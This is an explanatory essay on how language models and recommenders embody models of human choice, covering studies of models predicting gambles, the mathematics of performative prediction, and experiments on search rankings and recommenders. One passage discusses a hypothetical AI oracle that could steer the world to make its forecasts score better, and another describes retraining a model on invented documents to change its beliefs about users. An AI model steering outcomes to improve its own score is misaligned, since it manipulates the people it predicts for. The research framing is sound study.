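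Language models learn from a large amount of text, much of which describes people making decisions. In spring 2024, Liu and colleagues tested what five models had learned from it. They asked the models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems from an existing dataset. In each problem, people chose between two gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10.

When told to reason step by step, GPT-4o predicted that people would nearly always take the gamble with the higher expected value. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to what the humans had done than its predictions for humans were.

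The result depends heavily on the instructions. When GPT-4o had to answer without reasoning first, the correlation with expected value fell to 0.28. But its predictions also matched people's real choices less closely, with the correlation falling from 0.61 to 0.48.

The same models also made inferences about what people like. Someone who takes one candy when she could have had two others instead presumably likes it a lot, and more than someone who had no alternative. Liu and colleagues had the models rank 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular candy. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking in an earlier experiment, and both were close to the ranking produced by assuming that the chooser is rational. People apparently expect one another to be more rational than they are, and a model trained on what people write could easily have learned that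 expectation. Liu and colleagues also suggest that editors remove mistakes and bad reasoning from books and articles, so the published text makes people look more rational than they are.

Developers have since replaced all five models, and the results of newer studies are more complicated. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models sixteen classic psychology questions. In one, people who have just received $1,000 mostly prefer a certain $500 more to a coin flip for $1,000 more. People who have just received $2,000 mostly prefer a coin flip between losing $1,000 and losing nothing to a certain loss of $500. In both cases, the choice is between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so someone who switches is reacting to whether the outcomes are described as gains or losses.

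On the six questions about preferences, like this one, larger and newer models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus answered mostly as people do on four of the six, while the older Claude 2 did so on one. On ten questions about beliefs, which test things like judging probabilities, larger and newer models gave fewer human-like answers and more correct ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, while its predecessor got two. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human, and that more data and computing power make models better at statistics, but they did not test either explanation. The models may also have recalled some of the human-like answers, since many textbooks include these questions and people's usual answers.

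Although the study appeared in January 2026, its models are about as old as those that Liu and colleagues used. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested twenty newer models and 360 people on the same gambles, which they wrote themselves so that the models were less likely to have memorized the answers. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all trained in step-by-step reasoning, chose much like someone who maximizes expected payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for the conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

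The conversational models weren't much like people either. The highest correlation between any leading model and the human participants was 0.42, and reordering the options or rewording gains as losses affected the conversational models more than it affected people. The participants' correlation with expected payoff was only 0.14, largely because Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from it.

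These findings fit with those of Bini and colleagues if training in mathematical reasoning changed the trend. Ge and colleagues have some evidence for this. They compared open models from the same family with and without such training, and the versions trained for mathematics were consistently closer to expected payoff. But they used only three basic pairs of gambles. They also tested what models choose for themselves, whereas Liu and colleagues mainly tested what models predict people will choose, and a model that maximizes expected payoff could still predict that most people don't.

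Text can also give a model ideas about people's motives. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained separate copies of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on invented documents about how people use AI. The documents covered the same tasks for every copy, but one copy's documents portrayed users who mostly wanted to help others, while another's portrayed users who mostly wanted to exploit others. The remaining documents portrayed users who pursued legitimate goals of their own or only wanted to finish the task.

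The copy that had read about exploitative users treated people with suspicion, attributing bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, against at most 2% for the other copies. Kumar and colleagues also had the copies play a trust game. The model has $10 and can pass any part of it to a second player, who receives three times that sum and decides how much to give back. When the record showed ten exchanges in which the other player had returned very little, the suspicious copy sent an average of 8 cents if that player was a person and $7.19 if a random device with the same record determined the amount returned.

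When documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training text, the model endorsed the documents' account of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text. Its behavior is harder to interpret, because the copy trained on documents about exploitative users also helped with malicious requests more often than the original model did. The training had therefore probably changed the model's general character as well as its opinion of users. In the trust game, for both Qwen3-32B and OLMo, the copy trained on documents about exploitative users sent less to a stranger than the copy trained on documents about helpful users, but some of the other trust-game results differed between the two models.

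Kumar and colleagues also surveyed five leading models without extra training. The answers from all five described people as using AI mostly for legitimate self-advancement. This is a mild version of the self-interested person in economics textbooks, although it describes people's goals rather than how they choose. The experiments included no human users, so it remains unknown whether a model's assumptions about people change how those people behave.

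### When does a system embody a model?

A model of human choice is most clearly part of an AI system when the system's code contains the model's equation. Training on human comparisons is a less clear case than it looks. Developers use the Bradley-Terry rule to train a chatbot, but the released chatbot doesn't calculate it when answering a question. Black's sheets similarly listed option prices without the formula, and traders who used them still moved the market towards the formula's prices. A system can therefore have performative effects without containing the equation, provided that its outputs depend on the model.

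When a recommender is built to maximize clicks, any model of human choice is in the designers' reasoning. A firm that wants clicks because advertisers pay for them doesn't need a view about what its users want, and it would be odd to say that its recommender embodies revealed preference. Another firm could run the same software because it believes clicks show what people like. Only the second firm would be acting on a model of choice, though the effects on users might be identical.

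*Making Choices Rational* (Meyer and Werner, 2024) argues that today's decision software has inherited Herbert Simon's view of a decision as a choice among alternatives. In this view, a person lists the options, works out the consequences of each and compares them. Simon, who helped to found both artificial intelligence and the study of decisions in organizations, knew that people can't do this perfectly. He argued that they settle for an option that is good enough, but he hoped that computers would help them get closer to the ideal. The paper argues that this view leaves out other ways of deciding, such as asking what someone in one's position ought to do.

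They may well be right about the software, and a manager who has to enter options and criteria into a form is at least outwardly following Simon's procedure. But their evidence comes partly from advertisements and product descriptions, which show how sellers talk about decisions. Showing that managers now decide differently would require comparing them with managers who lack the software.

A language model contains no explicit equation for making choices, and often no designer intended one. Researchers can fit an equation to its choices, but a good fit may mislead. When Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to GPT-5.1, it predicted the model's choices almost perfectly, with a loss-aversion value of 1,000, the highest they allowed. Someone who weighs losses and gains equally would have a value of 1. Taken literally, the result means GPT-5.1 is extremely loss-averse, yet its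 choices were nearly the same as those of someone who maximizes expected payoff. Ge and colleagues therefore describe their fitted values as a summary of behavior, not as the mechanism behind it.

Similar results can also come from different processes. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compares people and models on a task in which they gather clues and then make a final choice. The two groups did about equally well overall. People were good at deciding which clues to gather and lost accuracy mainly at the final choice. The reasoning models were worse at gathering clues but better at the final choice. Someone who saw only the success rates might conclude that the models decide as people do.

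Evidence from inside a model can help. In one open model, the same study found that internal activity changed with more reasoning as the fitted equation had predicted. Kumar and colleagues measured whether a model internally represents a statement as true, using a measure calibrated on unrelated facts about cities and translations. In each of their retrained copies, the account of users given in that copy's own documents scored as more true than the rival accounts. Because they had chosen what each copy read, they could also show that the documents had caused the change.

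A language model arguably embodies a model of choice if that model's equation predicts its answers to new problems, even after someone reorders or rewords the problems. By this standard, the leading reasoning models embody expected-payoff maximization, at least for simple gambles. GPT-4o in 2024 embodied it in its predictions of other people's choices, but only when it reasoned step by step. The conversational models that Ge and colleagues tested don't meet the standard, because their choices change too much with the wording.

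A system's decision rule and its model of how people choose can affect users in different ways. A shopping agent that maximizes expected payoff will choose its owner's purchases by that rule, even if it has no model of her. A chatbot that models people as rational may infer the wrong preferences from a user's actions and then give her advice that doesn't suit her.

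## The mathematics of predictions that change what they predict

A recommender uses clicks that followed its own earlier recommendations to learn how likely people are to click on a video. If it put the video at the top of the screen because it predicted a click, the placement made a click more likely. Long before recommenders existed, economists argued about a simpler version of this feedback loop, in which people hear a forecast and react to it, and whether such a forecast can be right.

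### Can a public forecast be right?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast with enough authority would change what people did, and that this would make it wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe the mathematical reply of 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices, and Herbert Simon studied elections, where a forecast may draw voters to the likely winner or to the underdog.

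Suppose a pollster knows how voters will react to her forecast. If she announces that a candidate will get 60% of the vote, the candidate gets 55%. If she announces 50%, the candidate gets 52%. The first forecast is too high and the second is too low, so if the result changes continuously with the forecast, some forecast between 50% and 60% is exactly right.

Let p be the forecast and R(p) the outcome that follows it, both between 0 and 1. Since R(0) can't be less than 0 and R(1) can't be more than 1, the difference R(p) − p is zero or positive when p is 0, and zero or negative when p is 1. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the difference must be zero for at least one p from 0 to 1. For that p, R(p) = p, so the forecast comes true even after everyone has heard it. Mathematicians call such a p a *fixed point*. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, gives the same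 conclusion for forecasts of several quantities at once.

This refutes the claim that public forecasts must fail, but it doesn't tell the pollster how to find a correct one, and there may be several. It also requires continuity, which is a real restriction. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended the question to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

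### Retraining on clicks that the system caused

Suppose a video app predicts the probability p that a user will click on a cookery video, and displays the video more prominently when p is higher. Her true click rate becomes 0.2 + 0.6p. If the app predicts 0 and buries the video, she still finds it and clicks 20% of the time. If it predicts 1, she clicks 80% of the time. (The numbers are invented. Only trials of real recommenders can show how strongly people respond.)

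Before the app used any predictions, she clicked 20% of the time, so the first model predicts 0.2. Once the app acts on that prediction, her true rate is 0.32. The developers see that the prediction was too low and retrain the model on the new clicks, so it now predicts 0.32. When the app acts on the new prediction, her rate rises to 0.392. Further rounds give 0.435, 0.461 and so on towards 0.5, with each round removing 40% of the remaining gap. At 0.5 the prediction matches her true rate, so retraining changes nothing.

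Someone who saw only this series might conclude that she was growing fonder of cooking, but she responded to any given screen in the same way throughout. The series also shows why MacKenzie's categories apply to a particular forecast rather than to a whole system. The forecast of 0.2 is counterperformative because it was correct until the app used it. The forecast of 0.5 is Barnesian because it would have been wrong before the app used it but is correct in use.

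Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded this field, generalized the fixed-point argument to machine learning. A model has parameters θ, which in the click example are just the number p. The *distribution map* D assigns to each θ the data that people produce once the model is in use, written D(θ). A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a piece of data z. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

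PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

In ordinary machine learning the data would be fixed, and θ would appear only in the loss. Here it appears twice, so there are two things one might mean by the best model. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all. A *performatively stable* model, θ_S, only has to be the best fit to the data that it produces itself:

θ_S minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ_S)

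Retraining stops at a stable model, if it stops at all. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which it does. The first concerns people's response. The map is *ε-sensitive* if changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε, where the distance between two sets of data is the amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by how far it moves. The other conditions concern the loss. It must curve upwards by at least γ everywhere, so that each set of data has one clearly best model, and its slope must change by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the parameters. If

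ε < γ/β

then retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round leaves at most εβ/γ of the previous distance.

With squared error, (y − p)², where y is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, γ and β are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1. In the click example, ε is 0.6, the slope of the user's response, so 60% of the gap remains after each round.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of these conditions does not hold. The curvature condition is the most surprising, since in ordinary machine learning a loss without it only takes longer to minimize. Suppose the loss is y times θ, for θ between −1 and 1, and that y responds very weakly to θ, becoming 0.01θ. When θ is 1, y is slightly positive, so the best fit is θ = −1. That makes y slightly negative, so the best fit is 1 again. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever.

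When people respond strongly to a prediction, the same trouble can arise with an ordinary loss. Suppose a navigation app predicts the probability p that a side road will be jammed after a concert. Drivers avoid the road when p is high, so the true probability of a jam is 0.9 − 1.5p, or 0 if that is negative. If the app first predicts 0.2, the true probability is 0.6. After retraining, it predicts 0.6, and the true probability falls to 0. It then predicts 0, drivers return to the road, and the true probability rises to 0.9. From then on, the prediction alternates between 0.9 and 0 and is off by 0.9 each time.

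There is a fixed point here too, at 0.36, as the 1954 argument guarantees. But each full retraining moves a prediction near 0.36 to the opposite side, one and a half times as far away. Developers could instead move the prediction only a fifth of the way to the observed rate each time. Starting from 0.2, they would get 0.28, 0.32, 0.34 and so on, settling at 0.36. So some of what looks like unpredictable behavior by drivers would come from the way the developers update the model.

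### When the stable point is the worst one

Stability sounds like success, and in the click example the stable model passes the usual check: it predicts 50%, and the user clicks 50% of the time. Its squared error is another matter. If q is her true click rate, the expected squared error of a prediction p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². With q = 0.2 + 0.6p, this becomes:

0.20 + 0.20p − 0.20p²

The same error is also the sum of q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable her clicks are, and (q − p)², which measures how far the prediction is from her true rate.

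| Prediction | True click rate | Error from unpredictability | Error from a wrong rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.218 | 0.014 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 (stable) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.218 | 0.014 | 0.232 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The total error is highest at the stable point and lowest at 0 and 1. A prediction of 1 is wrong about her rate by 20 percentage points, but it makes her so much more predictable that the total error falls. The system predicts best by pushing her towards either extreme, and both are equally accurate.

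This depends on how strongly she responds. If her true rate were 0.3 + 0.4p, retraining would still lead to 0.5, but 0.5 would also have the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models must lie close together when people respond weakly and the loss function has enough curvature. In the original click example, their formula gives a maximum distance of 0.6, but every probability is within 0.5 of the stable point, so the bound does not rule out any prediction.

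One of them later returned to Morgenstern's question. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate social prediction is always possible and efficient, even when the response has jumps. Such jumps are common. For example, school counselors may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below some cutoff, so a tiny change in the prediction can make a large difference to the student.

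Perdomo's method makes forecasts one at a time and corrects for past errors. Before each forecast, one of his algorithms adds up the earlier errors for each candidate value between 0 and 1, giving more weight to errors from similar cases whose forecasts were close to that candidate. It then forecasts a value at which the weighted errors cancel out. If there is no such value, it forecasts 0 or 1, whichever helps correct the imbalance. After many rounds, the final predictor makes each new forecast using a rule picked at random from the earlier rounds. Its average error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, both overall and within many groups of people. The proof assumes that a prediction may affect the outcome but not the information used to make the prediction.

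An example in the paper shows why the randomness matters. Suppose an event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and with probability p − 0.01 if it is higher. No single forecast matches the event's actual probability. But a forecaster who says 0.5 half the time and 0.501 the other half is right on average, because the event happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and 49.1% after the second. Rounded to the nearest percent, the forecasts and the event's overall frequency are all 50%, so the record looks perfect.

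Those predictions are also nearly useless. They don't help anyone tell when the event will happen, and their squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. A forecaster who always said 0 would have an error of only 0.01, because the event would then almost never happen. Perdomo concludes that the old standard, a forecast that matches the outcome, is achievable but often undesirable. This seems right, although the example also counts against low squared error as a standard, since whether people are better off when the event almost never happens depends on the event.

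### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways in which a new model can do better. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a proposed replacement, and write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of θ on the data that people produce under φ. Then:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's loss on people as they behave now, and reducing it is called *learning*. The bracketed term is the change in loss caused by people behaving differently under the new model, and making it negative is called *steering*.

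Suppose the click model is at its stable point of 0.5, and the developers consider replacing it with a prediction of 1. On existing clicks, the new model has an error of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the current one. Once the new model is in use, the user clicks more and its error falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so it does better than the old model only because of steering.

A small change works the same way. On recorded clicks, a prediction of 0.6 has an error of 0.26, so developers who test only on old data would reject it. Developers who ran a live trial would measure an error of 0.248 and keep it. If they kept testing small increases and adopting those that worked, the prediction would eventually reach 1, even though no one intended to change the user's behavior. Systems that plan over many steps can also achieve gains of this kind.

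Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study a related problem for an imagined AI "oracle" that is scored on the accuracy of its forecasts and can influence the world by making them. A stop-gradient is an instruction to ignore one of the ways a change in a model's output affects its score. Using one to ignore the forecast's own influence removes the reward for steering and, as the title indicates, leads to fixed points. But the click example shows that a fixed point can still be far from where the user started.

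It is also hard to tell from the data whether a system has influenced anyone. If the user would click half the time whatever the app did, a model that predicts 0.5 would collect the same clicks as in the example. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that developers can often tell the two cases apart if they vary the predictions at random and record each one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds that developers can check whether a model is stable from the data it produced alone, but to check whether it is optimal, they would need to know how people would have behaved under every other model.

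### Measuring a platform's power over clicks

How much a firm can gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called *performative power*:

P = the largest value, over actions f in F, of the average over users u of E[distance(z(u), z_f(u))]

F is the set of actions the firm could take, z(u) is what user u does now, and z_f(u) is what she would do if the firm took action f. In the click example, suppose the app predicts 0.5 and could switch to any other prediction. It could lower her click rate to 0.2 or raise it to 0.8, so its power over her clicks is 0.3.

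Performative power measures the size of a change, not its direction. High performative power is therefore evidence of what MacKenzie calls effective performativity, but it doesn't show whether people become more like a model. A firm with no performative power can only learn to predict what people do, not influence it, much as a small farmer has to accept the market price of wheat. In a simple economic model, monopolists have the most performative power, and two firms with identical services have none because users can switch. Personalizing predictions increases performative power.

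*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024), which takes its title from MacKenzie's book, measured a search engine's power without its operator's cooperation. The researchers wrote a browser extension called Powermeter, which 85 people agreed to install. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the results, picked an arrangement at random, applied it and displayed the page, usually within about 40 milliseconds. Sometimes it left the page unchanged for comparison. It could swap results or remove advertisements and shopping boxes, but it never added anything. A participant who repeated a search got the same arrangement.

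The researchers collected 56,971 clicks over five months. They discarded some unreliable records and each participant's first four days, when people might have been thinking about the experiment. This left 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google. Google's first result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place.

| Change on Google | Clicks lost by the result |
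|---|---|
| First result moves down one place | 44% |
| First result moves down two places | More than half |
| Second result moves down one place | 39% |
| Shopping box appears | 23% |
| First result moves down one place and shopping box appears | 53% |
| First result moves down one place and ads and shopping box appear | 66% |

The last three rows cover only searches for which Google normally shows a shopping box, about 3% of the total. The extension could remove boxes and advertisements but not add them, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues worked out the effect of adding them by comparing pages where the extension had removed them with pages where it had left them in place.

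Random assignment makes this strong evidence that position causes clicks. The researchers had contacted the participants personally or by email, so they may not be typical. However, the European Commission had found an effect of similar size in British data for a move of two places. The effect of a permanent rearrangement by Google is less certain, because the extension changed only occasional pages for people who were used to trusting Google's order. If the first result were often poor, they might learn to look further down, and the effect of position would shrink.

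Mendler-Dünner and colleagues correctly write that position would have no effect if stable preferences alone determined clicks. Their experiment demonstrates that people's behavior changed, but not that their preferences did. The extension picked a new arrangement for each new search, and people responded at once. A participant whose preferences never changed could still click on the first result because she noticed it first, or because she took Google's ranking as a sign of quality.

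It also found something close to a stable point in practice. Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average, so a ranking system that learned only from raw click totals would keep its current order, even if that order were somewhat wrong. Google's order was not arbitrary, however, since its first choice received more clicks in the top position than the second or third result did when the extension moved it there. Developers who compared clicks across positions could therefore still learn something about relevance.

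In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping comparison service, and the European Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner repeat a thought experiment from the search study that applies the study's figures to a rival comparison site. Suppose that 80% of the site's search visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive while it is among the top two results. After reducing the 66% effect by a fifth to allow for visits from the second position, they estimate that Google could influence about 30% of the rival's traffic.

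### Limits of the framework

In the basic version of performative prediction, Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever the developers did before. In the click example, a prediction of 0.2 always gives a click rate of 0.32, even if the app has spent the previous year predicting 1 and filling the screen with cookery. The user can't form a habit, get bored or come to like cooking. The framework can describe changes in outcomes and behavior, but its central assumption excludes any preference shift that lasts after the model is gone.

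Researchers have added memory in later versions. Suppose that each month's click rate is halfway between the previous month's rate and 0.2 + 0.6p. After a long period at p = 1, the rate is 0.8. If the app then switches to p = 0.2, the rate falls to 0.56, 0.44 and 0.38 over the next three months and eventually approaches 0.32. Developers who measured it after one month would greatly overestimate the eventual rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that in one version with memory, retraining still converges under a modified condition on sensitivity. In this example, though, the effect of earlier months fades completely. To represent a permanent preference shift, the numbers 0.2 and 0.6 would have to depend on what the app had shown her.

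Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge two other omissions. The first is the effect MacKenzie studied, in which a market changes because traders use a theory in practice, not because of any particular prediction made with it. The second is the philosopher Ian Hacking's "looping effect", in which classifying people creates and changes the categories themselves. The first omission matters more for models of choice. A recommender might use the equation for a noisily rational user, fit her utilities to her clicks and reach a stable point, where its predictions are as good as the equation allows for the behavior it produces. She would not necessarily have become more rational, because an equation with adjustable numbers can fit many kinds of behavior.

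De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, object to the aims of the whole approach. Drawing on fifteen years of applied work in government and public policy, they argue that performativity is the normal condition of applied machine learning, while the literature treats it as a technical challenge to be solved. A model that decides which cases prosecutors examine first, for example, is supposed to change what happens to those cases. They would judge such a model by comparing its effects with what the institution did before, and would keep revising it instead of looking for an equilibrium.

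*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two medical examples. In one, a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, so staff arrange follow-up care and she stays well. In the other, a model predicts that a patient will die, so doctors withdraw treatment and he dies. Only the second prediction came true, yet most people would much rather have the first model. Fybish and Susnjak also report a warning from the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. If designers welcome performativity because its effects are good, their values may make the predictions less credible, but if they try to cancel it out, they may lose the benefits.

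The objection applies better to the retraining theorem than to the field as a whole. Perdomo points out that the loss can reward an outcome directly instead of measuring accuracy. If a hospital counts each readmission as a loss of 1, the performatively optimal model is the one whose use leads to the fewest readmissions, however inaccurate its predictions are. The mathematics doesn't determine who should choose the loss. De Unánue and Sobrino say this decision is political and belongs to the people with a stake in the result. If the video app's owners chose the loss and counted each click as a gain, the optimal prediction would be 1.

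## How recommendation changes what people choose

The video app in the earlier examples decided only how prominently to display a cookery video. Real recommenders choose from thousands of items in a five-step loop. They estimate a user's tastes from what she has watched, rank the items by how well they match the estimate, show her the top of the list, record what she clicks, and retrain on the record. Showing her the list can change what she does, and when the recommender is retrained, its developers may mistake that change for something she wanted all along.

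### Mistaking exposure for preference

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, describe the first two steps in a form that covers most common recommenders. The software keeps a list of numbers for each user (θ) and another for each item (β), and scores an item by multiplying them pair by pair:

score = θ₁β₁ + θ₂β₂ + …

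Suppose the app keeps just two numbers, one for cookery and one for football, and estimates a user's tastes as 0.8 and 0.2. A video about match-day pies, with 0.6 for cookery and 0.4 for football, scores 0.56. A match report, with 0 and 1, scores 0.2, so the app puts the pie video higher on her list. In *matrix factorization*, a popular method, the software finds the numbers that best reproduce the table of who watched what, without anyone deciding what the numbers stand for.

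In Chaney and colleagues' simulations, a user sees a ranked list and multiplies how much she expects to like each item by n^(−0.8), where n is the item's position. She then chooses the item with the highest result. The formula is meant to approximate how click rates fall as people go down a list. The first item keeps its full value, the second 57%, and the tenth 16%. If she expects to like the first item by 0.5 and the second by 0.8, she compares 0.5 with 0.46 and chooses the first, even though she expects to like the second more.

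The app records that she watched the first video and not the second. If the developers treat this as evidence of her tastes, retraining raises the scores of videos like the first and lowers the scores of videos like the second. The better video might be in tenth place next time, where it would have to be more than six times as good as the top one for her to choose it. The data now contain a preference that she doesn't have, even though her tastes haven't changed.

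Developers can correct for this by giving more weight to clicks on items that few people would have noticed. Suppose one video gets 300 clicks from 1,000 showings at the top of the screen, and another gets 60 clicks from 1,000 showings in a slot that people look at a fifth as often. If each of the 60 clicks counts five times, both videos score 300. Chaney and colleagues briefly tested weighting in their simulations and found that it could make users better off and their behavior less uniform. To weight clicks this way, developers must record what the system displayed as well as what people clicked.

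Researchers who use old data have the same problem. Many of them test new methods on ratings from MovieLens, a film site run by a university research group. The site uses *collaborative filtering*, which recommends films that people with similar records liked. Its members presumably found some of their films that way, so a new method of the same type will probably do well on their ratings, whether or not it would suit them better.

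### Simulated users

To see what happens after many rounds, Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 people, with ten new items arriving at each step. They compared four recommenders, which ranked items by popularity, attributes, what a user's friends had chosen, or matrix factorization. They also included a random list and an "ideal" list based on everyone's true tastes.

They measured how alike two people's choices were by dividing the number of items both chose by the number at least one chose. If two people have each watched ten videos and four are the same, the result is 4/16, or 0.25. People with similar tastes should make some of the same choices, so the question is whether their choices overlap more than they would if these people were shown the ideal list.

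When the four recommenders trained only once, they produced slightly more overlap than the ideal list did, and the excess soon faded. When they retrained at every step, all four produced more overlap than the ideal list, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain for users. The community as a whole became most alike under ranking by popularity and least alike under ranking by attributes. The users who benefited least were generally those who had become most like their nearest neighbor.

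Some of these results follow from the assumptions. The simulated users favor items near the top of a list because the formula makes them, so that preference isn't a finding. Their tastes are also fixed, so only their behavior could become more uniform. The difference between training the recommender once and training it repeatedly is more informative, because the users followed the same formula both times.

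The main comparison paired people who were most similar according to the recommender's numbers, and the people in each pair came to act more alike than their tastes warranted. Their behavior therefore moved towards the model's description of them, which is Barnesian performativity, though only in a simulation.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user whose tastes change. She has a level of interest, μ, in each item, and clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). Her interest in an item rises by a fixed step after she clicks on it and falls by the same step if she sees it but doesn't click.

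Suppose a user's interest in an item rises by 0.5 when she clicks on it and falls by 0.5 when she is shown it but doesn't click. At an interest of 0, she clicks half the time, so her interest stays the same on average. After two clicks, her interest is 1, she clicks 73% of the time, and the next showing raises her interest by 0.23 on average. Once her interest has moved away from 0, it tends to keep moving in the same direction. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the system keeps showing her the item forever, her interest grows or falls without limit.

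They then simulated 100 items, with five on display at each of 5,000 steps. A recommender that knew the user's current interests perfectly drove them to extremes faster than two that had to learn them by trial and error. A recommender that picked items at random also drove them to extremes, but much more slowly. In this model, the user's reactions cause the extremes, and the recommender affects only how fast they develop. The surest way to prevent them is to keep adding new items so that no single item is shown endlessly.

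A simpler version in the same paper shows how much her later interest depends on that reaction. Suppose each cookery video she is shown multiplies her interest by 1 + k. If k is 0.1, she likes cookery more with every video, and after 50 videos her interest is 117 times what it was. If k is −0.1, she gets sick of it, and her interest falls to about half of one percent of what it was.

The main simulation by Jiang and colleagues includes both kinds of reaction. They draw the step at random from between −0.01 and 0.01, and when it is negative, clicking on an item makes the user less interested in it. Her interest then hovers around 0, so their claim that interest in every item goes to infinity holds only for positive steps. They assume that people's preferences shift this way, and acknowledge that testing the assumption would require a good measure of interest, which nobody can observe directly.

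### Telling people what they will like

Some sites predict how many stars a user will give a film. Researchers can test Barnesian performativity very directly by showing users false predictions, chosen at random, and checking whether their ratings move towards those predictions.

The group that runs MovieLens was the first to test whether showing people a predicted rating changes the rating they give, in *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003). Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad* describes three experiments with the site's members. In one, people rated films they had rated before while looking at "predictions" that sometimes differed from their earlier rating. Their ratings were mostly consistent but tended to move towards the prediction, and some people changed a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse. In another, people rating films for the first time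 also moved towards the prediction, whether or not it was accurate. The third experiment compared rating scales.

The members also expressed dissatisfaction when the predictions were inaccurate. Joseph Konstan, one of the group's leaders, concluded that a system that deliberately gives false predictions gains some influence at first but later loses trust. This loss of trust would limit how long false predictions could remain self-fulfilling.

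People who rate a film from memory may be unsure what they thought of it, so Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues asked people for ratings immediately after they had watched something in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013). Their slides, *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems on Our Views and Behaviors*, describe three experiments.

In the first study, participants rated 105 television shows, supposedly to give the recommender data, and then all watched the same episode of one show. Those who saw a predicted rating of 4.5 stars out of 5 rated the episode significantly higher than those who saw 1.5. Most of this difference came from the low prediction, which pulled ratings below those of a control group that saw no prediction, while the high prediction did not raise them significantly. When the researchers presented the recommender as unreliable,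 the prediction made no significant difference.

The second experiment used a real recommender. Participants watched a show they had never seen, which the system predicted they would rate between 2.5 and 3.5 stars. The researchers showed them no prediction, the true prediction, or the prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars. The true prediction had no effect compared with showing none, but ratings after the raised and lowered predictions differed significantly.

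The third experiment used jokes, which are short enough for one person to rate many. After rating 50 jokes, each participant read 50 more, most shown with a predicted rating that was either accurate or off by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars. On average, each star of error moved the participant's rating by 0.35 stars in the same direction. When the error was 1.5 stars, ratings ended up about half a star from the recommender's actual prediction.

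Suppose someone would give a joke 3 stars if left alone, but the site tells her she will give it 4, and she gives it 3.35. Seeing the prediction moved her rating about a third of the way toward it. The site would also measure its error as 0.65 stars, although its prediction was 1 star away from the rating she would have given on her own.

If the site took 3.35 as its new prediction and asked her again, the same arithmetic would give 3.12, then 3.04, and her ratings would return to the stable point, her own opinion of 3. But sites seldom ask people to rate the same thing repeatedly, so her 3.35 is more likely to stay in the data and raise the predictions for people with similar tastes, who may then be influenced in turn. Cosley and colleagues make the related point that opinions shaped by recommendations may be less useful for recommending things to others.

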